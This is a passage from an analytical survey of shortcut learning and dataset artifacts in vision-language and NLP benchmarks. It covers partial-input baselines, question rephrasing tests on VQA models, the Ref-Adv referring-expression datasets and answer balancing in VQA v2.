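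The small number of distractors explains much of the rest. A Google-Ref photograph contains two to four objects of the target's category, with an average of 2.64 (the target and 1.64 distractors). A system that always knew the right category and guessed at random among its members would be right 39% to 42% of the time with one guess and 79% to 84% with two, depending on how the photographs divide between two, three and four objects. The sieves' two-guess accuracy of 84.2% is therefore about what knowing the category alone would give. Their one-guess accuracy of 48.8% is somewhat higher than knowing the category would give, perhaps because Sieve I also learned which sizes and positions are typical of targets.

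The photograph-only CMN reaches 41.1% with one guess because the rule for selecting objects makes the target's category predictable from the photograph. The language is then needed mostly to choose between two or three objects of the same kind. The full CMN beats the sieves by almost 22 points with one guess, which shows that it has partly learned to make that choice too.

### Endings without stories

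The story-ending classifier of Schwartz and colleagues is simpler than any of these networks. It is a logistic regression, which gives every feature of an ending a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability that the ending is "right". It never sees the four sentences before the ending. The features are:

- the length of the ending in words
- sequences of one to five words, in which a part-of-speech tag such as "noun" replaces each noun, verb, adjective and adverb
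- sequences of four characters

Replacing the content words keeps the classifier from learning much about the topics of endings, so it has to rely more on their style. The official training stories have no wrong endings, so Schwartz and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,366 endings from the development set and tuned it on another 374.

The classifier correctly labelled 64.5% of single endings from the test set, against 50% for chance. It scored 63.9% using only character sequences and 61.2% using only word sequences. A proper noun at the start was one sign of a wrong ending, while the word "and" and a final past-tense verb were signs of a right one. The same method distinguished the endings of the original stories from right endings with 68.5% accuracy and from wrong endings with 75.6%.

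In the actual Story Cloze Test, exactly one of the two endings is right, so Schwartz and colleagues made sure the two labels differed. If the classifier gave both endings the same label, they flipped the one it was less confident in. This is equivalent to choosing the ending with the higher probability of being right. It gave an accuracy of 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best published result.

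Accuracy can rise from 64.5% on single endings to 72.4% on pairs without the classifier finding anything new in the pairs, because comparing two endings is easier than judging one. If the scores of right and wrong endings follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair are unrelated, 64.5% on single endings corresponds to about 70% on pairs. The other 2 points may be chance, or may arise because one person wrote both endings, so the writer's habits cancel out in the comparison.

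Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) got a similar result at about the same time. Their neural model, which also saw only the endings, scored 72.5%. Because a different kind of model reached nearly the same accuracy, the finding is unlikely to depend on the particular features that Schwartz and colleagues chose. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) also found that features of the endings did well, while measures of an ending's similarity to its story did poorly. The paper suggests that the training data contain too little background knowledge for a model to learn how stories and endings relate. If so, the models relied on style partly because they could not learn the intended rule from those data.

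#### Adding the story back

Schwartz and colleagues also measured what the story adds. They trained a language model, a network that assigns probabilities to text, on about 100,000 complete stories. The obvious way to use it is to pick the ending with the higher probability given the story. This scored only 55%, because an ending made of common words gets a high probability after almost any story. They therefore divided by the probability of the ending without the story:

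score = p(ending | story) / p(ending)

Suppose the story raises the probability of a bland ending from 1 in 100 million to 2 in 100 million, and that of a more specific ending from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million. The bland ending is still twice as probable, but its probability has only doubled, while the specific ending's has increased 100-fold. Choosing the ending with the larger proportional increase therefore selects the specific one. This method scored 67.7% on the test, so most of the language model's success depended on correcting for how probable each ending was without the story.

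Finally, they gave the classifier the logarithms of both probabilities and of their ratio as three extra features. The combined system scored 75.2%, a record at the time. This was 2.8 points higher than the classifier had scored using style alone, and 7.5 points higher than the language model had scored using the story. Because the two sources of information overlap, neither difference measures how much of the combined system's success is due to style.

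A model can also fail to benefit from the story because of how it processes the text. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* reports higher accuracy when the model is given only the last sentence of the story than when it is given all four. Leaving out the first three sentences does not help people understand a story, so this network was probably poor at combining the sentences.

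### Training on the test set

Newer tests often come without training examples because their designers intend them for general-purpose models that have already learned from enormous amounts of text. Researchers therefore have no examples for retraining a model on partial input, and a model that answers without the image may be using general knowledge instead of a pattern in the test. Brown and colleagues propose the Test-set Stress-Test, which addresses both problems.

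They split the test questions at random into five parts. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts and then answers the fifth. They repeat this until the model has answered each part once, always after training on the other four. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and for numerical questions it depends on how close the answer is. They then subtract the score of the same model before any of this training:

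gain = score after training on the other parts − score before training

The model's prior knowledge of the world contributes to both scores, so it largely cancels out in the difference between them. That difference mostly reflects what the model learned from regularities in the test.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
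| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.) The large gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, where a program generated the questions from templates. MMMU, a collection of questions from many academic disciplines, shows no gain, even though GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the MMMU multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without the image mostly by using knowledge, whereas VSI-Bench has patterns that a model can learn from the test itself.

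MMStar serves as a control because its designers had already excluded questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks would have looked equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Training then raised the MMStar score by 5.4 points and the VSI-Bench score by 13.6.

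The gains are less exact than the table suggests. Measured by how often the model's first choice is right, MMMU shows a gain of 5.4 points instead of a loss of 0.7. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of an option letter. Counting such replies as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4, because the training also teaches the answer format. Several VSI-Bench questions can share one video, which might let the model learn facts about a particular room. But when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part of the data, the gain only fell from 17.9 to 17.0. The gain on VSI-Bench remains larger than the gain on MMMU after all these corrections.

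A model can learn a test's shortcuts without seeing its answers, by training on questions generated the same way. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that they generated with VSI-Bench's templates from different scenes. Its score with the videos rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. When they tested the same model without the videos, its score still rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7. Without this second comparison, a reader could mistake the whole 20.4-point rise for better spatial understanding.

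#### Removing the questions that give themselves away

The stress test also scores each question separately, by how well the model answered it after training on the other parts. Brown and colleagues use such scores in Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, runs the diagnosis again on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Repeating the diagnosis is necessary because removing questions changes the statistics of those that remain. If a designer deletes many counting questions with the answer "2", then "3" may become the best guess.

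Any smaller test will produce somewhat different scores, so Brown and colleagues compared their pruning with randomly removing the same number of questions. They measured the gap between LLaVA-Video-7B's scores with and without the videos, after the model had trained on the 10,000 questions. On the original VSI-Bench, the gap is 12.4 points. Automatically removing 54% of the questions, with separate quotas for each question type, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7, while random removal left it at 12.2 to 12.4. Hand-written filters for each question type, at the same removal rate, widened the gap to 16.7 and lowered the score without videos from 44.7 to 32.0. Brown and colleagues released this version as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

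A score of 32.0 without videos means shortcuts remain. The filters also changed what the test measures by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. On MMMU, pruning had no more effect than random removal, as expected if MMMU has few patterns to prune.

The scores of individual questions are much less reliable than the average. Brown and colleagues also ran the diagnosis with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, using hand-made features such as the average size of each kind of object. Of the 1,132 questions removed by at least one method, only 68 were removed by both the random forest and the language model.

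Two papers from October 2026 urge similar caution about judging individual questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 20.2% of MMStar's questions, a group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it, but coincidence alone would produce 17.0%. *EvaOmni* (2026) looked for questions about videos with sound that two text-only models each answered correctly in both of two runs, but warns that even such repeated success does not prove a question flawed.

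### From the data to the model

A partial-input score does not show whether a model given the full input uses the same cues, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also notes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in natural language inference data, goes further and takes above-chance scores to suggest that models learn to exploit the patterns. Srikanth and Rudinger use a thought experiment to show the gap in that inference. A person who learns a task from examples with the context removed can learn only the artifacts, but a person given the same examples with the context may still learn to do the task properly.

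Whether full-input models also rely on only part of the input varies by dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* compares partial-input scores with the behaviour of full-input models. Its test replaces one part of an input with the same part of a random other example and checks whether the model changes its answer, as it should when the two parts no longer belong together. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, partial-input models scored 20 to 30 points above the majority-answer baseline, and most full-input models changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. In reading comprehension, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points above the baseline, but the full-input models changed their answer in over 95% of cases.

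A higher partial-input score therefore does not imply that the full model relies less on the rest of the input. But the 95% figure does not prove understanding, because a model that only checks whether the question and the passage share words would also detect that a random passage does not belong.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* uses an artificial dataset to show how a pattern can escape every partial-input model. Its designers added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The premise gets A, C or E and the hypothesis B, D or F, and the combination encodes the label:

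| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help a model that is given only one of the sentences. A model given both can predict the label from the two code words together, without understanding either sentence.

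Real data contain weaker versions of this. A model that saw only the hypotheses of a standard inference dataset scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The noun is useless to a person, but adding it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. Designers who filter a dataset until partial-input models fail on it may therefore leave in shortcuts that combine one part of the input with a fragment of another.

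The comparison with the full model has a weakness of its own. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that differences between two trained models are often small and can come from random starting values or from how carefully someone tuned each model. Even a large advantage for the full model would not show that it relates the question to the picture. It could form one opinion from the text and another from the image, and add them up. A model of this additive kind has the form

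score(text, image) = g(text) + h(image)

for each possible answer. It cannot really answer questions about a picture. A picture of a clock adds the same amount to the score for "yes" whether the question is about a clock or a dog.

Hessel and Lee therefore work with a single trained model and compute the additive model closest to it. They run the trained model on every combination of a text and an image from the test data, including mismatched ones. The additive score of a pair is the average score of its text over all images, plus the average score of its image over all texts, minus the average over all combinations. If accuracy falls when these scores replace the originals, the interaction between text and image was improving the model's accuracy.

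They tried this on LXMERT, a leading model of the time, using VQA v2, which Goyal and colleagues had balanced. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the same answer scores 23.4%. About 30 points depended on considering the question and the picture together, which a question-only score could not have revealed. On seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the sentiment of illustrated tweets, removing the interaction often lowered performance little or not at all. This was true even of models that had beaten a simple additive one, so their advantage usually came from something other than the interaction.

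A model may rely on an interaction between its inputs other than the intended one. A model that predicts the label from a pair of code words, one in each sentence, would lose all its accuracy under this procedure, just as a model that understood both sentences would.

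## Trained models tested on altered inputs

Researchers can find out which rule a trained model has learned by changing its input without retraining it. This shows what that particular model relies on, which Cirik and colleagues' retraining on shuffled phrases does not. Another model trained on the same data may behave differently.

The interpretation of a result depends on whether the change should affect the answer. If someone replaces a photograph of a yellow banana with one of a green banana and the model still answers "yellow", it was not using the colour in the photograph. If someone puts "tell me" in front of the question and the answer changes, the model is responding to something irrelevant. A new answer after a change that should matter is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model uses the changed part somehow, perhaps not in the intended way.

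### Half a question and many photographs

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, examined three models that had learned from VQA's training questions. One combines an LSTM's output for the question with features of the whole photograph. Another adds attention to regions of the photograph. The last, which also uses attention, won the VQA Challenge of 2016. These are the results on VQA's validation questions:

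| | LSTM and whole photograph | With attention | 2016 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.1% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Questions with the same answer after half the words | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Share of its accuracy the model keeps with half the words | 68% | 74% | 67% |
| Common questions with the same answer for at least half the photographs | 56% | 42% | 40% |
| Correlation of accuracy with unfamiliarity of the question and photograph | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
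| Correlation of accuracy with unfamiliarity of the correct answer | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.47 |

For the half-question figures, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh gave each model longer and longer beginnings of a question. In one case, the LSTM model answered "yes" after "How" and "2" after "How many", then kept answering "2" to the end of "How many different directions are the benches facing?" They describe this as jumping to conclusions. But settling on an answer early is not a fault if the remaining words add little. On another question, the same model answered "kite" after "What type of" and "grass" after "What type of surface". "Grass" was correct, and the rest of the question ("is the man standing on") did not call for a different answer.

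The accuracy figures give weaker evidence that the models settle on an answer too early. The LSTM model scores 24% with no question, about 37% with the first half and 54% with the whole question, so it gains more from the second half than from the first. On yes/no questions, however, the attention model is as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question, which is consistent with the strong language priors in openings such as "Is there a".

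Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested whether the models used the photograph by examining their answers to the 263 questions that people had asked about at least 25 validation photographs each. For 56% of these questions, the LSTM model gave the same answer for at least half the photographs. The inputs are natural because people asked each question about each photograph, but the correct answer may also repeat. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, so a model that always answers "snow" is always right. On questions where the 2016 winner gave the same answer for between 50% and 55% of the photographs, its average accuracy was 73%, compared with its usual 60%. Only when the correct answers differ do repeated answers prove that a model is not using the photograph. Goyal and colleagues therefore built VQA v2 from pairs of similar photographs with different answers to the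 same question.

The correlations in the table come from a comparison that used unaltered inputs. For each test question and its photograph, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found the most similar training examples by comparing the model's internal values just before it produces an answer. Two of the models were less accurate when even the nearest training examples were far away, while the winner's correlation was not significant. All three were less accurate when the correct answer differed from the answers to those training examples. The LSTM model, for example, got the colour of some green safety cones wrong after training on similar questions about orange cones. Its training data included cones and green things, but the model did not combine the two.

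These correlations are suggestive at best, because unusual questions may be harder for any system and because Agrawal, Batra and Parikh chose the number of neighbours that gave the highest correlation for each model. They also point out that the behaviour is "correct" in a sense, since training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its dataset.

### Rewording the question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked for the words that a VQA model relies on and then used them against it. The model was an LSTM with attention that scored 61.1% on the validation questions. They measured the importance of each word with a method called integrated gradients:

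contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the probability that the model gives to its answer, x is the list of numbers that represents the question, and x′ is the list for an empty question. The method moves from x′ to x in small steps as α goes from 0 to 1. At each step it measures how strongly a small change in xᵢ would affect the probability. It then multiplies the average of these effects by the total change in xᵢ to get xᵢ's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference in probability between the real question and the empty one. If the probability of "very" is 0.1 with an empty question and 0.8 with the real one, they sum to 0.7.

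For one question, Mudrakarta and colleagues asked the model "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and it correctly answered "very". Few words in the question contributed much to that answer. When they replaced some of the words that contributed little, asking "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building", the model still answered "very".

Across the dataset, the most important words were mostly generic ones such as "what", "how", "many" and "there". In a more systematic test, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It had to choose one of 3,000 answers, so it could not mark a question as senseless, but a model that depended on the subject should have changed its answer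 more often.

When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. It kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no words at all, so "color" adds only a few points. That 44.3% amounts to a score of about 27%, while always answering "yes" scores about 30% on VQA, so it does not show that the model relies largely on the image, as they suggest.

They also added phrases that leave the meaning of a question unchanged. Three of these contain generic words that the model treats as important, and the other three do not:

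| Words before the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |

The phrases without important words serve as a control. VQA questions rarely begin with either kind of phrase, so a model might fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity seems to lower the score by 5 to 11 points. The phrases with important words lower it by 26 to 29 points, and length does not explain the difference, since "answer this for me" and "in not many words" both have four words.

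Mudrakarta and colleagues also report an accuracy of 19% when a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each of the three harmful phrases. Under the same rule, accuracy is 46.9% with the milder phrases. Both figures are worst cases, because an attacker gets three tries at every question. They don't measure how often the model would fail on ordinary questions.

### Shuffled and rewritten expressions

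Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, ran the test that Cirik and colleagues' retraining left open. They trained four systems on normal phrases from Google-Ref and shuffled the words only in the test phrases. They also divided the test set according to whether people need the word order, and wrote new phrases for a set they named Ref-Adv. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

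| System | Full test set | Full test set, shuffled | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Akula and colleagues' Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 42.9 |
| CMN | 69.4 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| MattNet | 78.5 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 65.9 | 54.6 |
| ViLBERT | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| People | – | 83.7 | 98 | 95 | 96 |

CMN loses 3.0 points when the test phrases are shuffled, the same loss as when Cirik and colleagues retrained it on shuffled phrases. The trained system makes little use of word order, although its designers built it around relations between objects. ViLBERT has no such built-in structure but was trained on 3.3 million captioned images before its training on Google-Ref. It loses 12.2 points from shuffling, so it uses word order.

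The human figure in the shuffled column comes from a test in which five crowd workers saw each photograph with its shuffled phrase and boxes around the objects, an average of 8.2 per photograph. At least three of the five picked the target in 83.7% of cases. Akula and colleagues conclude that these cases do not require reasoning about linguistic structure. They put those 8,034 phrases into Ref-Easy and the remaining 1,568 into Ref-Hard.

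The conclusion is somewhat too strong, because people can unscramble words. Someone who reads "tree dog the under a" will probably work out "a dog under the tree" and may then use its structure to find the dog. The study shows that people can usually find the object without being given the original word order, but they may have reconstructed that order themselves. They do need the original order for one of the Ref-Hard phrases, "A chair with a purse hanging from it", because the shuffled words could equally well describe the purse.

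A fall in accuracy after shuffling does not prove that a phrase needs its word order, because a model may be worse than people at unscrambling. Akula and colleagues shuffled the words in samples of 1,500 phrases from each set and gave them to ViLBERT. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 points on Ref-Hard and 11.3 points on Ref-Easy. People had found the target from the same scrambled words in Ref-Easy, so some of ViLBERT's loss comes from its difficulty with scrambled text.

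The rewritten phrases avoid this problem because they are normal English. For each Ref-Hard phrase, Akula and colleagues identified the objects that people had most often confused with the target. They then asked three workers to describe each of these objects, reusing at least three of the nouns and adjectives from the original phrase. For example, "The glass of water next to the saucer with the cup on it" became "The cup on the saucer, next to the glass of water". Three other workers checked each new phrase, and the 3,704 phrases for which at least two of them found the intended object were kept.

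A system that matches words to objects and ignores the relations between them tends to choose the same object for both versions of a phrase and get the new one wrong. CMN behaves like this. It is almost as accurate on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy, but its accuracy drops by 19 points on the rewritten phrases. MattNet and GroundNet each drop by more than 11 points.

ViLBERT's fall differs from the others because little of it comes from rewriting the phrases, although Akula and colleagues take the falls in all four systems' scores as evidence of shortcuts. ViLBERT scores 15 points lower on the rewritten phrases than on Ref-Easy, but it already scores almost 14 points lower on Ref-Hard, which contains only original phrases. Rewriting lowers its score by just 1.1 points more. The 14-point gap could reflect weak handling of relations, or something else that makes Ref-Hard difficult. Ref-Hard's phrases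 are longer, and 21% of its targets are people, compared with 37% in Ref-Easy. Human accuracy differs by only 3 points between the two sets, so whatever makes Ref-Hard difficult affects ViLBERT much more than it affects people.

### A second dataset called Ref-Adv

Once general-purpose models scored above 90% on RefCOCO, a harder test was needed to tell them apart. Dong and colleagues built one in 2026 and gave it the same name as an earlier test, Ref-Adv. It contains new phrases for 5,000 objects in photographs from two public collections, COCO and Open Images. Every target has at least two distractors, including at least one hard distractor, which fits part of the phrase but not all of it.

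For most of the phrases, they used the language model GPT-4o in steps:

1. A program numbers the objects of one category in a photograph.
2. GPT-4o picks the two most similar objects, which become the target and its hard distractor.
3. It lists features that separate this pair from the other objects, and features that separate the two from each other.
4. It combines just enough of these features into a phrase, sometimes by negating a feature of the distractor.

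GPT-4o tended to add redundant details when Dong and colleagues asked it for a phrase in a single step, which would have let a model find the target from part of the description. Three people checked every phrase, and only the 18.7% that all three accepted went into the dataset. The dataset also includes some phrases written by people. The final phrases average 11.5 words, and 21% contain an explicit negation, compared with 1% in RefCOCO.

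Dong and colleagues altered the phrases in three ways and gave them to finished models. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025, in per cent:

| Phrase | RefCOCO | Google-Ref | Dong and colleagues' Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Words in random order | 82.8 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0 | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| "the one" | 35.1 | 38.3 | 21.4 |

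The model scores 58.3% when it writes out its reasoning before answering and 54.1% when it answers directly. A second model, InternVL-3-14B, shows the same pattern after all three alterations.

Word order matters most on Ref-Adv. Randomly shuffling the words in each phrase lowers the model's accuracy by 9.9 points on RefCOCO, 14.6 on Google-Ref and 16.8 on Ref-Adv. Because the starting scores differ, the model loses 11%, 16% and 29% of its correct answers, respectively. When the model is given only the photograph and the words "the one", it scores 57.6 points lower on RefCOCO and 36.9 points lower on Ref-Adv than it does with the real phrase. Shuffling therefore removes 17% of the phrase's contribution on RefCOCO and 46% on Ref-Adv.

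The deletion test is harder to interpret. Another language model removed one descriptor from each phrase and rewrote the rest, and scores fell by 4.7 points on RefCOCO and 6.4 on Ref-Adv. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts of this kind. The 1.7-point difference seems weak support for that conclusion, even though the proportional losses are 5% and 11%.

The Ref-Adv result is hard to interpret partly because accuracy there cannot fall very far. If every descriptor is necessary and deleting one leaves two objects that fit the phrase, a model that finds both and guesses between them will score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 51.9%. It may have been guessing in most cases, or it may have found most of the targets it got right without needing the deleted descriptor. Comparing its answers to each phrase before and after the deletion would help distinguish these possibilities.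 The RefCOCO result is clearer. Guessing between the target and even one distractor would give only 50% there, but the model scored 88.0%, so it seldom needed the deleted descriptor.

The phrase "the one" does not identify any object, so Dong and colleagues take success with it as a sign that the model has learned regularities from training data similar to the test data. The score on Ref-Adv may be lower simply because Ref-Adv has more distractors. Most RefCOCO targets have only one distractor, so a model that identifies only the right category and then guesses has an even chance of picking the target. On Ref-Adv, where targets have at least two distractors, its chance is at most one in three.

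### Harder phrases or harder pictures

The model's score falls from 92.7% on RefCOCO to 58.3% on Ref-Adv, but this is weaker evidence about the rule the model learned than the effect of changing a single phrase, because the two datasets differ in several ways. Ref-Adv has different photographs and more distractors for most targets, and its smallest targets are about 30 pixels across, compared with 105 in RefCOCO. A model without any shortcut would probably score lower on Ref-Adv too.

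People also find the dataset fairly hard. Dong and colleagues report that two groups of human experts scored 90.3% and 80.6% on a random sample from the public subset of 1,142 cases. The best model they tested on the subset, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 68.0%. Both human scores are well above that, so errors in the dataset cannot account for most of the model's failures.

In September 2026 the best single-model score on the subset was still 68.0%, according to Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*. They combined three open models from different developers by choosing the region on which the most models agreed, which raised accuracy only to 69.8%. Averaging the boxes in that region gave 70.2%. Always choosing the correct model when at least one was right would have given 78.2%. In the remaining 22% of cases, none of the three found the target. The models evidently share many weaknesses, but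 their shared failures do not show whether they misread the phrase or the picture.

Special training can narrow the gap between scores on RefCOCO and on Dong and colleagues' Ref-Adv. In *ReferFlow*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that scored 87.4% on RefCOCO and 42.5% on Ref-Adv. They trained it on 1.6 million examples, a quarter of which break a complex phrase into steps and mark the objects found at each step. Its scores rose to 94.6% and 67.7%. Some of the improvement may come from more familiar pictures, because the step-by-step examples use photographs from Open Images, one of the two sources for Ref-Adv.

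Gao and colleagues also report scores for other models, which show that RefCOCO is now a poor guide to performance on the harder Ref-Adv. The specialised system WeDetect-Ref scores 94.2% on RefCOCO and 52.5% on Ref-Adv, while the general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B scores 92.5% and 66.7%. Neither Gao's team nor Sato's reports Ref-Adv scores for the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, so the best current performance may be higher.

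In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked models about the attributes of one object in a crowded scene, such as a particular bottle among many. In the normal version, a long phrase identified the object. To test how much of the difficulty came from interpreting the phrase, they marked the object in the picture instead. Accuracy rose by about 15.5 points on average, so working out the reference causes a good deal of the difficulty, but not all of it. The best score without marking was about 52.8% on real photographs, and adding 15.5 points would still leave it below 70%.

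Mundra and colleagues also greyed out or painted over other objects in the scene, leaving the target unchanged. Accuracy rose again, which suggests that similar objects interfere with a model's perception of the target. Their scenes contain about 48 other objects of the target's category, many more than a typical Ref-Adv photograph, so the effect on Ref-Adv may be smaller. But some errors on Ref-Adv probably have the same cause. For example, a model can interpret "the car that is not silver" correctly and still choose the wrong car because it misidentifies its colour.

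## Tests with deliberately changed answer statistics

If a model relies on a regularity in its training data, its score should fall on a test that removes or reverses that regularity. Several groups have built such tests by keeping the wording of questions and changing how often each answer occurs with each kind of question or picture.

A rough formula shows how much a fall can reveal. Suppose a model answers a share r of the questions with a shortcut that is right with probability c, and the rest by looking at the picture, which is right with probability v:

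score = r × c + (1 − r) × v

If the new test lowers c to c′ and v to v′, then

fall in the score = r × (c − c′) + (1 − r) × (v − v′)

Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of questions on the old test and 50% on the new one, and the model's score falls by 10 points. If the model is as accurate as before when it uses the picture, it takes the shortcut on 25% of the questions. But if the new pictures are also harder, and the model's accuracy when it uses them falls by 8 points, the same 10-point fall implies that it takes the shortcut on only about 6%. Designers therefore try to change how often the shortcut is right while keeping the pictures equally hard, which is difficult.

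### Pairs of similar photographs

To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second, similar photograph that would change the answer to each question in the original dataset. They used the internal values of an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker saw these 24, the question and the original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", for example, the new photograph had to show a woman. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photograph. The resulting dataset has about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs, almost twice as many as the original.

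A question-only model has to give the same answer for both photographs, so it can be right about at most one of each true pair. Partial credit makes this limit slightly less strict, because the same answer can earn credit on both photographs if the ten people disagree.

Not every question has a true pair. Workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions, often because the object was too small to appear in the similar photographs, or because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as the old one. Hudson and Manning (2019) say in *GQA* that the repair misses 29% of questions, which matches 22% plus 9% of the remaining 78%. They also object that it leaves the answers to open questions largely unbalanced. The two answers in a pair must differ, but many pairs can use the same two common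 colours. Still, the average entropy of the answers within each question type rose by 56%.

The missed questions probably include many with the strongest priors, like the one about the banana. On VQA v2's yes/no questions, always answering "yes" scores 61.2%, and a question-only model trained on the new data scores 67.0%. In a true yes/no pair, "yes" is right for one photograph and "no" for the other, so a model gains nothing from reading the question, apart from partial credit. The question-only model's 5.8-point advantage must therefore come mostly from questions without a true pair.

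*NaturalBench* (2024), a later test, also pairs photographs and balances the answers for every question and every image. On one of its scores, a model earns a point only if it answers a question correctly for both images, which a question-only model cannot do.

### What the older models lost

Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the original data and tested them on both the original and the new validation sets. They then retrained the models on the new data, using first a sample about as large as the original training set and then the whole set. These are the scores in per cent:

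| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training (old size), new test | New training (all), new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| LSTM and whole photograph | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| HieCoAtt (with attention) | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| MCB (2016 winner) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

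They take the drops between the first two columns as confirmation that the models had learned language priors. The question-only model lost 6.8 points, and the models given photographs lost between 6.1 and 6.8. MCB's lead over the question-only model was 12.15 points on the old test (60.36 − 48.21) and 12.82 points on the new one (54.22 − 41.40). The leads of the other two models changed by only 0.03 points.

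The photograph therefore contributed about as much on the new test as on the old one, while the models lost about as much accuracy as a model with only the language prior. One would expect this from models that combine a prior with some real information from the photograph. A model that ignored the photograph would have done no better than the prior-only model on either test.

Scores fell further on the new examples than the overall figures show, because the new validation set still contains the original photographs. Only about 93,000 of its 214,000 examples are new. The overall scores imply that MCB scored about 46% on the new examples, 14 points lower than on the originals, and that the question-only model scored about 33%, almost 16 points lower. MCB's overall loss was 10.8 points on yes/no questions but only about 3 points on the others, which is consistent with the priors on yes/no questions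 having inflated its score.

Retraining on the same amount of new data raised MCB's score by 1.9 points and the question-only model's by less than 0.1. MCB evidently learned to use the photograph more when the question alone predicted the answer less well. With all the new data, its lead over the question-only model grew to 16.1 points, though part of that may come from having twice as many examples. HieCoAtt answered both questions correctly in 13.5% of pairs before retraining and 17.7% afterwards. It gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs before and 49.4% afterwards, so even the retrained model often failed to distinguish them. Scores have since risen a great deal, and *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2024) gives 84.03% as the best VQA v2 result at that time.

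### Harder pictures, doubtful labels and new patterns

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are visually difficult as well as balanced. They chose photographs that have similar VGGNet features, and two of the three models in the table also use VGGNet features. MCB uses a different network and lost slightly less accuracy.

If the new photographs had been much harder, the models' leads over the question-only model should have shrunk, but they did not. This is fairly good evidence that difficulty was a minor cause, though it is not conclusive. When guessing from the question alone fails more often, the image can help on more questions, and this could have hidden some loss in the models' ability to read the new photographs.

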